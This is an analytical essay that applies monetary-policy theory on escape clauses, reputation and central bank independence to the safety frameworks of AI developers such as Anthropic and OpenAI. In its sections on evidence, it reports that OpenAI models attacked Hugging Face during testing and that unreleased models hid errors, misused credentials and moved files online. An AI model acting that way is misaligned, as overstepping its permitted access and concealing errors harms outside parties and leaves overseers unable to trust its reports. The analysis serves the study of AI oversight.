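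Severance can also be abused, because a head of safety who expected to be fired for poor work could block a launch just to qualify for the payment. Requiring written reasons when the launch is refused would make this harder, especially if an arbitrator outside the company decided whether the reasons were given in good faith. The arbitrator shouldn't require the refusal to have been correct, because the danger may never become visible if the company holds the model back.

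## Escape clauses in monetary rules and in AI safety frameworks

A rule that works well in ordinary times can do serious harm in an emergency. A central bank that must always deliver zero inflation can't respond to a banking panic, and a developer that must hold back a model can't release it to help stop an attack already under way. An escape clause allows the institution to depart from the rule in stated circumstances. This makes a strict rule more workable, but people who want to break the rule can claim that those circumstances have arisen.

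Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, proposed that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and use discretion after large shocks. The policymaker has to be penalized for each departure from the rule, or they will use discretion in normal times as well.

### What a departure should cost

Suppose the rule in the inflation game is zero inflation, with λ at 0.5 and k at 4 as before. Out of every eight years, six have no shock, one has a shock of −8 and one has a shock of +8. The variance is still 16, so the losses are comparable with those under the cautious banker. The official who applies the rule shares society's preferences but suffers a fixed penalty for each departure from it, such as a humiliating appearance before parliament. Society's loss excludes this penalty because it hurts only the official.

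Once the official has seen the shock, departing from the rule reduces the loss by

λ²(πe + k − ε)² / (1 + λ)

If people expect zero inflation, this gain is 2.67 in an ordinary year and 24 after a shock of −8. A penalty of 10 therefore deters departures in ordinary years but not in a crisis. Because wage-setters foresee occasional departures, they expect inflation of about 0.5% on average. This raises both gains slightly but doesn't change the official's decisions.

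| Price of a departure | When the official departs | Expected inflation | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary years and crises | 2.12% | 17.88 |
| 10 | Crises only | 0.52% | 14.96 |
| 30 | Never | 0% | 16 |

When the penalty for departing from the rule is 2, the official departs so often that the rule barely constrains policy. Society loses slightly more than the 17.33 it would lose with no rule, because the official still keeps inflation at zero in a boom, when prices should fall. When the penalty is 30, the official never departs, so policy does nothing to soften a crisis.

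If the penalty for departing from the rule is 5, the outcome depends on what wage-setters expect. If they expect departures only in a crisis, the official would gain 3.4 by departing in an ordinary year, which is less than the penalty, so the official keeps to the rule. If they expect departures in ordinary years too, they ask for higher wages, the gain rises to 6.2, and the official departs. The economist Maurice Obstfeld found the same danger with fixed exchange rates, where a government may abandon the rate because people expect it to.

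*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) adds an escape clause to Rogoff's conservative central banker. The government appoints the banker but can overrule the banker's decision if it accepts a fixed penalty. The banker ignores this threat after a small shock, but after a large one allows just enough extra inflation that overruling isn't worth the penalty.

Suppose the banker cares only about inflation, and overruling the banker adds 10 to the government's loss. The government will tolerate inflation up to 2.58 points away from the rate it would choose itself. In an ordinary year it would choose 1.4%, so it accepts the banker's choice of zero inflation. After a shock of −8 it would choose 4.06%, so the banker allows 1.48%, the lowest rate the government will tolerate, and keeps control. Society's average loss is 14.91, compared with 16 if the government could never overrule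 the banker.

In Lohmann's model, the government's power to overrule the central banker changes policy even though the government never uses it. A central bank or safety committee with no recorded overrides may therefore still be under pressure. Lohmann's banker adjusts policy towards what the government wants, which helps society because the government in the model shares society's preferences. A safety committee that softened its decisions to avoid a confrontation with the board would be moving towards the company's preferences, not the public's.

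### Exits from monetary rules

Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited the banknotes the Bank of England could issue without holding gold or silver against them. The Act had no escape clause. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, people hoarded notes because they feared the Bank would reach its limit and stop lending. Each time, the government wrote to the Bank, promising to ask Parliament for a legal pardon if it broke the limit. In 1847 and 1866 the letter alone calmed the panic, and the Bank stayed within the limit. In 1857 the Bank exceeded it, and Parliament passed the pardon.

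The government attached conditions to the letters. In 1847 it told the Bank to charge at least 8% interest and said that any extra profit should go to the public. In the two later panics the rate was 10%. The high rates gave borrowers who could wait a reason to stay away, and the Bank had little to gain from prolonging the emergency. But after three rescues, bankers could reasonably expect a fourth and keep smaller reserves.

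*The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1995) describes a more orderly way to suspend a rule. Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price. A government could suspend the promise during a major war if it restored the old price afterwards. Britain did so in 1797, while at war with France, and restored the old price in 1821. The United States suspended the promise during the Civil War and resumed payment in gold in 1879.

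Outsiders could easily verify that a war had started, and a government was unlikely to start one just to print money. Returning to the old gold price usually required a painful fall in other prices. Governments that returned anyway showed lenders that the suspension of gold convertibility had been temporary, which made it easier to borrow in the next war. But the pain could be excessive, as in Britain, which returned to its pre-war price in 1925, struggled with an overvalued currency and high unemployment, and abandoned gold in 1931.

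Modern overrides depend more on procedure. New Zealand's 1989 Act let the government order the Reserve Bank to pursue a different objective for up to 12 months. The government did not have to show that there was an emergency, but it had to publish the order and present it to Parliament. In Britain, the Treasury can use its reserve power only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case.

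These cases suggest five tests for an exit:

- Can outsiders verify that the trigger has occurred?
- Does someone other than the beneficiary invoke the exit?
- Does the user have to publish the fact?
- Does the departure expire?
- Does it cost the user something?

The British reserve power does poorly on the first two tests. People can disagree about which circumstances are extreme, and the Treasury, which decides, may itself want lower interest rates. The parliamentary vote and the three-month limit partly make up for this. An escape clause therefore doesn't need to pass every test, but if its trigger is vague, it needs to do well on the others. Applying these tests to AI developers is an inference from monetary history.

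### Anthropic's exception grows

Version 1 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, allowed a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped. AI also had to be useful in defending against the threat. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly "to the extent possible".

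Under this version, an ordinary competitor's carelessness did not release Anthropic from its commitments. Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines and textbooks. According to a footnote, the company left other companies' language models out of the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom".

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of its policy. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the exception applies if another leading developer passes a capability threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. That developer's actions must also pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards because it would be adding only a small amount of risk.

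The new trigger no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic could invoke the clause based on a forecast about a rival's unreleased model. Anthropic no longer promised to consult governments before loosening its safeguards. Instead, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause didn't set a minimum level for the weakened safeguards or a date for restoring the old ones.

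The exception was also easy to miss because it appeared in a footnote to the rules for amending the policy. Williams and Freund point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, and they fault Anthropic for letting readers believe otherwise. Under another footnote, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could use their judgement to resolve unintended ambiguities. This gave the company a way to loosen a requirement without invoking the exception.

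Under version 2, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Version 3 dropped the implied pause. Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and promises to delay for stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful.

This change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy applied the strict rule unless the company had a reason to leave it, whereas version 3.4 applies it only if the company has "clear evidence" about its lead or "strong evidence" about its rivals' safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that the company will often lack enough information to tell whether these conditions are met and will have to use its best judgement. The default under uncertainty has therefore shifted from holding back to going ahead, although Anthropic says it may still pause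 in other circumstances.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it does not commit to delaying a launch until it has done so. Williams and Freund welcome this promise as support for a "race to the top".

The procedure for relying on rivals' behaviour has become stricter. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the comparison with rivals is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises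 on changes to the policy, must approve it too.

### OpenAI's conditions and Google's caveat

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information showing that they are.

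Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The text does cover that case, but only under the three conditions. OpenAI's trigger is better than the one in Anthropic's second version because it requires an event that has already happened. Outsiders can see a public release and test the model, but the clause also covers models a rival has developed in secret, which outsiders can't easily confirm.

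A rival's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, advises on whether safeguards are sufficient for a launch, and it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it does so. A careless release by a rival could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient. OpenAI would not have to formally change its requirements, and the three conditions would not apply.

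Google DeepMind once said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, no longer contained that sentence. Version 3.1 keeps the reasoning that Google's safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This caveat has no trigger and doesn't specify what Google would do if others failed to provide that protection. Google could cite it to support loosening its safeguards later, but it isn't specific enough for the five tests to be applied.

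They do apply to the other provisions:

| Test | Anthropic, version 1 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders verify the trigger? | Partly | Hardly, if it rests on a forecast | Hardly, though Anthropic must explain its comparison | Yes for a release, hardly for secret development |
| Does someone else invoke it? | No, but Anthropic must consult governments | No | No, but the Trust can refuse approval | No |
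| Does the company publish its use? | As far as possible | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes |
| Does it expire? | No | No | No, but a new report is due every three to six months | No |
| Does it cost the user something? | A public defence of the decision | Spending on the case for regulation | An account of its efforts to encourage regulation | Staying safer than the rival and sharing evidence |

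None of the provisions has an expiry date, the easiest of the five features to add. A company that weakened its safeguards because of one rival's release could keep them weak after the rival fixed the problem.

### Why nobody seems to have used an exit

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it used one of these exceptions. In July 2026 Anthropic still said that what it feared, a developer pausing alone, had not happened. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is some evidence that OpenAI hasn't used the clause, but it isn't evidence about the ordinary assessment.

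OpenAI's Astra model came closest to testing the clause. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards rather than the weaker ones the clause would have allowed. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, adds that OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this hurt its competitive position.

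Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the text before any model reached the critical level, so the rewrite doesn't prove that it wanted looser rules. But a developer has little need for an escape clause if it can rewrite a rule when the rule starts to constrain it.

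Anthropic also dealt with much smaller problems by amending its policy. In the policy's first year, it completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay, said that the extra time had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months. That was a sensible response to a minor breach, which the policy's exception about rogue states could hardly have covered. In 2026, Anthropic also removed the implied pause by amendment, without first invoking the exception.

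In escape-clause theory, an official won't use an escape clause if changing the rule is less burdensome. Anthropic's exception based on rivals' conduct required it to acknowledge high overall risk and campaign for regulation, while an ordinary amendment needed only board approval, consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust and publication. An escape clause therefore matters only if amending the framework is at least as burdensome as using the clause. A company could achieve this by, for example, delaying amendments for several months or requiring an outsider's consent.

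### Does the exit keep careful developers at the frontier?

Anthropic fears that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. This is a serious argument for some kind of escape clause, because keeping strict safeguards may protect nobody if they would only send customers to a company with none.

The argument is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get working instructions for a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, attackers will use that model, and a second company's safeguards will stop few of them. The argument is weaker when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model. A rival's uncontrolled system doesn't make a second one safer, and running both increases the risk of disaster. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers models that can improve AI systems as well as those that can help make weapons.

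Small additions to the risk can also accumulate. Suppose one careless company creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and four others each add one percentage point by weakening their safeguards. Each of the four could plausibly say that its decision made no meaningful difference, but together they would raise the risk to 14%. A company using this defence should therefore estimate what will happen if its competitors use it too, since they could cite its weakened model to justify weakening their own safeguards.

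An exit with the right penalty could still make a promise more durable. In the earlier launch example, the developer gains 4 by loosening at an ordinary launch, but 13 if a rival's launch raises the loss from holding back to 15. If using the exit carried a penalty of 8, the developer would keep its promise at ordinary launches and loosen only in response to the rival. It would then end with 10 − 8 = 2, compared with −3 under an unconditional promise. A developer that expected to face such rivals frequently would refuse the unconditional promise but might accept one with this exit.

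A company could set such a price by committing in advance to pay a large sum to independent safety researchers or to cancel its executives' bonuses for the year. An outside tester could confirm that the rival had released a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and the exception could lapse after 90 days unless the tester confirmed it again. These terms would prevent a company from using a vague fear of competition to excuse every launch. But the price would at most compensate the company's supporters, and it would not reduce the harm of 20 that the launch in that example could cause to other people.

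## Why reputation needs outcomes that people can see

The fear of losing people's trust can make someone keep a promise even without a binding rule or an independent official. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) shows when that fear is strong enough. This only works if people notice when a promise is broken, and a broken promise about inflation is much easier to notice than one about the safety of an AI model.

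### A promise that lasts because the game repeats

In this version, wage-setters and the policymaker play the inflation game every year. If the policymaker keeps its promise, wage-setters believe it the following year. If it breaks the promise, they expect the discretionary inflation rate for one year and then believe it again.

With λ at 0.5 and k at 4, breaking a promise of zero inflation lowers this year's loss by 2.67, from 8 to 5.33. Next year people expect 2% inflation, so the loss is 12, which is 4 more than if the policymaker had kept the promise. If δ is the weight the policymaker gives to next year relative to this one, the policymaker keeps the promise when 4δ is at least 2.67, so δ must be at least 0.67.

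A less patient policymaker can still make a believable promise, but the promised inflation rate has to be slightly higher. If δ is 0.5, the lowest rate people will believe is about 0.29%. The loss is then 8.08, only slightly more than with zero inflation. In Barro and Gordon's example, extra output is worth the same however much there already is, so the gain from cheating is larger and a promise of zero inflation is never quite believable. With a discretionary rate of 2% and a δ of 0.9, the lowest believable rate in their example is about 0.1%. A war or a recession raises the lowest believable rate because surprise inflation is then worth more.

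The mechanism fails if everyone knows when the game will end. In the final year the policymaker has no future trust to lose, so it cheats. People foresee this and expect high inflation that year regardless, so the policymaker has nothing to lose by cheating the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If the game might end at any time, the future counts for less. With δ at 0.9 and a 30% chance each year that the game ends, the effective weight is 0.63, which is too low to support zero inflation. Similarly, a developer that expected one launch to decide the AI race would treat that launch as the final year, and its earlier good behaviour would be a poor guide to what it would do then.

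People also need to agree on what counts as a breach and how long to punish it. In *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, Rogoff (1986) found no convincing reason why millions of wage-setters would settle on a good arrangement when many worse ones are equally consistent with the model. He also found it implausible that a tiny breach would raise expected inflation as much as a massive one. He thought it too early to conclude that reputation had made legal limits on monetary policy unnecessary.

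### When a breach looks like bad luck

The model has so far assumed that wage-setters notice every breach. If they notice one only with probability q, and never wrongly suspect an honest policymaker, the promise holds when δq is at least 0.67. With δ at 0.9, q must be at least 0.74. A longer punishment can make up for weaker detection. Two years of distrust would be enough if q were 0.5, and q could be as low as 0.07 if people never forgave a breach.

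Never forgiving seems attractive only because the policymaker in this version is never punished by mistake. Barro and Gordon point out that when inflation depends partly on luck, people will sometimes punish an innocent policymaker, so severe punishments become harmful. Suppose one honest year in ten looks like a breach and distrust again lasts a year. With δ at 0.9, q must then be at least 0.91. If more than about 16% of honest years look like breaches, even certain detection isn't enough, because the policymaker will often lose people's trust whether or not it behaves.

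Delay weakens reputation too. If people always discover a breach, but only four years later, the loss of 4 is discounted to 0.9⁴ × 4, or 2.62, when the policymaker decides, which is just below the gain of 2.67.

Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, explained why people might be unable to recognise a breach. A central bank has to forecast how much money people will want to hold, and outsiders don't see the forecast. If inflation turns out high, the bank can blame an honest forecasting error. In the version Rogoff describes, people expect high inflation in the next period whenever current inflation exceeds a certain threshold. With the right threshold the bank never cheats, but large forecasting errors still trigger this punishment occasionally. People then have to punish a bank they know is innocent, because otherwise it would have no reason not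 to cheat in future.

Publishing the bank's forecast would at best solve part of the problem. Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, used a variant of Canzoneri's model to show that the bank can't reveal its forecast both precisely and credibly, even if it wants to. A bank that wants extra output has a reason to distort the forecast, and people know this. The bank may be able to make a vague announcement that people believe, but it would give them only part of the information.

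A central bank may also prefer to keep its priorities secret. Rogoff discusses a model in which the bank's desire for extra output varies from year to year. In his simplified example, the bank is equally likely to choose zero or 2% inflation. If people know the bank's priorities each year, they expect the right rate and the bank can't surprise them. If they don't know, they always expect 1%, so the bank can create surprise inflation in the years when it most wants extra output. In exchange, inflation is lower than people expect in the other years, when the bank cares less about output. Rogoff suspects that secrecy would be a mistake for a bank that people already trust, since it makes that trust harder to maintain.

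Both problems are likely to be worse for AI, though this is an inference. A developer knows much more about its model than outsiders do, and decides how thoroughly to test and monitor it. If it monitors less, outsiders also have less to find.

### Imitating a tougher official

People may also be unsure what kind of official they are dealing with. Backus and Driffill (1984), in *Inflation and Reputation*, applied a theory of reputation from game theory to this case. An official who is tempted to inflate can keep inflation low for a while to pass for one who is tough on inflation. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, calls this a masquerade. The masquerade can last for years even if everyone knows when the official's term ends, but an official who has made no binding commitment will certainly inflate in the final period.

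Good behaviour is evidence of commitment only to the extent that an uncommitted official might have behaved differently. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the official is committed to zero inflation, and a 50% chance that an uncommitted one would deliver it this year anyway. After a year of zero inflation, they should raise their estimate that the official is committed from 20% to 33%. If they were sure that an uncommitted official would also have delivered zero inflation, they should leave the estimate at 20%.

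Keeping inflation low can cause recessions while people doubt that the official is committed to it. With a discretionary inflation rate of 2% and an interest rate of 10%, people in Barro's model expect inflation of about 0.9% throughout the period when an uncommitted official might give in. A committed official delivers zero inflation each time, which causes a series of mild recessions. Even at the start of the final period, after a perfect record, people are only 55% sure that the official is committed. Backus and Driffill similarly find that trying to reduce inflation may cause a recession even if prices are perfectly flexible.

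Rogoff describes a possible solution, which he credits to John Vickers. A tough official can sometimes prove their toughness by causing a fall in prices that a weaker official would find too painful to copy. An AI developer could try to prove its caution by holding back a valuable model for longer than a careless company would tolerate. Anthropic's six-week delay may not have been costly enough to prove this, since the company's shares rose and a careless rival might have been willing to do the same.

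### Twenty launches without a catastrophe

Inflation figures usually come out every month. If luck moved inflation by about one percentage point in a typical year, four years of figures would normally be enough to distinguish a central bank averaging 2% inflation from one averaging zero.

Catastrophes caused by AI should be much rarer than that. Suppose that each launch has a 0.1% chance of causing one if the developer is careful and a 1% chance if it is careless. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The careful developer has a 98% chance of completing 20 launches without a catastrophe, and the careless one 82%. Someone who starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless should be only 55% confident that it is careful after 20 clean launches. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 325 clean launches.

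A developer that understood this would have little to fear from loosening. In the earlier launch example, loosening gains it 4. A trusted developer that keeps its promise gets 6 from each launch, and one that nobody trusts gets 0. Suppose that supporters never forgive, and that the developer gives each launch 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Keeping their trust for all future launches is then worth 54. If supporters react only to a catastrophe, loosening raises the chance of losing their trust by 0.9 percentage points, so the expected loss is about 0.5, far less than the gain of 4.

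If supporters could see the loosening itself, a 7% chance of noticing it would be enough to deter the developer. Concern for a reputation for safety therefore deters loosening much more effectively when people can see what a developer does than when they can see only the outcomes.

A safety authority would find it even harder than a central bank does to earn a good reputation from outcomes. When it blocks a launch, nobody sees the harm the model would have done, but the company can estimate its lost sales. When it approves a launch, a catastrophe is unlikely to follow even if the authority was careless. The public would struggle to tell a prudent authority from an obstructive one, or a lenient authority from one that had correctly judged the models safe.

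### Financial stability is the closer parallel

Central banks face a similar difficulty in their other main task, preventing financial crises. Bailey devoted most of his April 2026 speech to it. A government wants a stable financial system but may be tempted to relax its standards to get more lending and growth, much as it is tempted in monetary policy. Delegation makes sense here too, but Bailey considers it "a less robust contract". No single number captures financial stability, and success means that no crisis occurs.

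Bailey also thinks that financial stability attracts more direct lobbying than monetary policy. Everyone has an opinion about interest rates, but a financial regulator tells particular firms to do things they would not have chosen. Any one requirement may look dispensable, even if the whole set is essential. His example is the debate over bank capital, where a government may have to choose between the central bank and the firms it regulates. Other government departments also want a say, because the rules affect growth and the distribution of income. New rules may require changes to legislation too, so the central bank regularly negotiates with the government.

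In Bailey's experience, the pressure is strongest when a regulator deals with individual firms rather than the whole system. An AI safety authority would face this pressure in every decision, since it would have to tell a specific company that it could not launch a specific model.

Vigilance also fades. Regulators and governments neglected financial stability before the 2008 crisis and gave it intense attention afterwards. As a crisis recedes, lobbying grows, although good times are when banks should be building up their defences. Bailey quotes the economist Hyman Minsky, who thought it natural for people to believe after a while that a new era had arrived. An AI safety authority could likewise expect to seem less necessary after each year without a disaster, although with risks like those in the example, a year without one is very weak evidence of safety.

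Carolyn Wilkins, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, drew a similar contrast in her May 2026 conference slides, *Central Bank Independence: Mandates, Balance Sheets and Governance* (Wilkins, 2026), speaking for herself. She notes that inflation figures arrive often enough for a central bank to explain a miss as it happens, so the public can check whether the bank is doing its job. Weaknesses in the financial system may not cause losses for years, and success is "often counterfactual", meaning that it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The delay creates a risk of forbearance, in which a supervisor puts off acting against a weak bank. The AI equivalent would be allowing a launch with a known weakness because an attack might never come.

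Wilkins recommends that when central banks use powerful crisis tools, they explain their reasons publicly, fully assess the costs and benefits beforehand, and undergo independent reviews afterwards. An AI safety authority could do all of this without a numerical target.

Bailey makes a more ambitious suggestion, which is to describe both of a central bank's tasks as protecting the value of money. Price stability preserves what a pound will buy, and financial stability preserves people's confidence that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in another. He leaves open whether this covers everything. In a reply, OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey's rethink of central bank independence needs one more step*, the economist Biagio Bossone supports the idea and wants to ground it in the special nature of central bank money. A clearer purpose may help a central bank defend its independence,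 but it doesn't give the public a way to measure whether the bank has prevented a crisis. Bailey concludes that independence in financial stability is "not robust enough". He runs one of the institutions that would gain from stronger protection, but Wilkins and Bossone also accept that success in financial stability is hard to measure.

### Evidence that doesn't require a catastrophe

AI developers and their supporters could use other evidence to judge safety, which differs in who controls it and how quickly it becomes available. The timings below are rough estimates.

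| Evidence | Who controls the data | How soon it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | The developer, unless an outsider is affected | Within days for the developer if it is monitoring well, much later or never for others |
| Incident reports | The developer, which usually writes them | Days to months after the incident |
| Outside evaluations | The evaluator, but the developer grants access | Before the launch, if the evaluator has enough time |
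| Audits | The auditor, working from the developer's records | Usually months after the decision |
| Scored forecasts | The forecaster, though an outsider can record the result | When the forecast period ends, for example after 90 days |

Near misses are useful evidence about a developer because they are more common than catastrophes. Suppose independent testers break a careful developer's safeguards at one launch in ten, and a careless developer's at four in ten. Two failures in 20 launches are then about 92 times as likely from a careful developer as from a careless one. Someone who began with even odds should be 99% sure the developer is careful, compared with 55% after 20 launches without a catastrophe. But this helps only if the same carelessness causes both minor failures and disasters. A company could become good at preventing the failures that outsiders count while neglecting a rarer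 danger.

The developer also tends to see the warning signs first. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which its models attacked Hugging Face during testing, lists related activity in May and early July. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced the attack days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. If the models had affected only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

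Incident reports can give outsiders this information. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) adds that the incidents involved unreleased models, and that the misbehaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. A count like this is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran and how hard it looked for incidents.

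If supporters lose trust in a developer whenever it reports an incident, they punish it for being honest, much as wage-setters in Canzoneri's model punish an innocent central bank. They would do better to punish developers only for concealing incidents or failing to fix them. A regulator could help by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of events by the same deadline, along with the number of tests it ran.

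Outside evaluations have the advantage of coming before launch. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, then launched it publicly on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Such an evaluation can show what a model can do, but not whether the developer will maintain its safeguards afterwards. An evaluator that depends on the developer's permission may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result for fear of losing access to the next model.

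Audits fit the reputation model best because an auditor can examine what the developer did. In the launch example, an audit with a 7% chance of detecting loosening is enough if supporters never forgive and the auditor never makes a false accusation. If the auditor wrongly accused an honest developer at one launch in 20, the chance of detection would need to be about 16%. That still seems achievable, but an honest developer would then permanently lose its reputation after 20 launches on average. If supporters restored their trust after five launches, the chance of detection would need to be about 26%.

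An auditor needs more than the developer's own summary. After the July incident, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. Such quotations can help outsiders judge whether the developer has understood what went wrong.

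Forecasts can also help, although a developer has the same reason to slant its forecasts as Oh and Garfinkel's central bank does. Scoring forecasts of rare disasters afterwards does little to prevent this. Independent forecasters who have seen the same test results could publish their own risk estimates before each launch. If the developer's estimates were repeatedly lower than theirs, supporters could ask for an explanation without waiting for anything to go wrong.

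## How central bank independence is measured and whether it lowered inflation

To find out whether delegating monetary policy lowered inflation, economists need to measure how independent each central bank is, then separate the effect of independence from that of other differences between countries.

### Scoring the law

The standard way to measure central bank independence is to score the law that governs the bank. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) did this for up to 72 countries in each of four periods between 1950 and 1989. They scored 16 legal features from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent) and combined them into four groups.

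| Group | Features | Weight | What scores 1 | What scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governor | 4 | 20% | A term of over eight years, for example | The government can dismiss the governor unconditionally |
| Making policy | 3 | 15% | The bank alone sets monetary policy | The bank has no say |
| Objectives | 1 | 15% | Price stability is the main goal, and the bank has the final word in a conflict | The stated goals leave out price stability |
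| Lending to the government | 8 | 50% | The law forbids advances | The law sets no limit |

For example, a governor's five-year term scores 0.5, and appointment by the whole cabinet scores 0.25. Protection against dismissal over policy scores 0.83, and a ban on holding another government post scores 1. These four scores average about 0.65, which adds 0.13 to the bank's total.

The weights are a matter of judgement, but Cukierman and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the features equally. Interpreting the laws was a bigger problem. Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini had published another index in 1991, which separated political independence (such as how the board is appointed) from economic independence (whether the bank must finance government debt). *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) cites Mangano's comparison of the two indices, which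 covered nine features in 17 countries. About a third of the scores raised significant problems of interpretation. In nearly 60% of the countries, the two teams disagreed about whether the central bank could legally buy debt directly from the government.

Both indices mostly compare countries with each other. In *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, Romelli compiled a newer dataset of changes to countries' central bank laws, which have generally increased independence. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* reports that most of this movement began in the 1990s, in both rich and poor countries, and that many people consider these reforms relatively easy to carry out. That ease is a reason for caution, because a government may pass such a law without intending to be bound by it.

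### Counting governors

Argentine law gave the central bank's governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, the average governor lasted about a year. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor. They seriously doubted a central bank's independence if its governor changed more than 0.2 to 0.25 times a year, or once every four or five years. Most governments face an election about that often, and a governor who expects to leave before the government does is in a poor position to resist it.

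Low turnover is harder to interpret, because an obedient governor can also keep the job for a long time. Iceland replaced its governor once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of any rich country in the sample. Knowing when governors left would help, because those who leave just after a change of government are more likely to have been forced out, but the 1992 figures don't separate these departures from others.

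Cukierman and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to monetary specialists and got usable answers for 23 countries. It asked, for instance, whether the central bank had ever clearly won a conflict with the government. By this measure, central banks in developing countries were clearly less independent than those in rich ones, although the two groups' legal scores were almost the same.

The figures for the 1980s show how far law and practice can diverge:

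| Country | Legal score | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 41% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 143% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3% |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 0.20 | 5% |

These inflation rates are logarithmic, which makes high inflation look lower than it was. Turkey's 41% is about 51% a year in ordinary terms, and Argentina's 143% is about 318%. Turkey's central bank had almost as much legal independence as the Federal Reserve.

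### The link with inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries. Inflation was higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank, but political control seemed to make little difference to growth or unemployment. Barro and Gordon's model predicts this pattern. Rogoff's model fits less well, because it predicts that a cautious central banker will make output less stable, and Alesina and Summers found little sign of that.

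Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence predicted lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. By their estimate, a rich country that moved from Japan's legal independence score to West Germany's would have about 3 percentage points less inflation. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors was the better predictor. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 changes of governor a year went with a rise in inflation from, for example, 11% to 18%. Inflation may cause some of this turnover, because high inflation discredits a governor. When they compared successive decades, high turnover and high inflation each predicted the other in the later decade.

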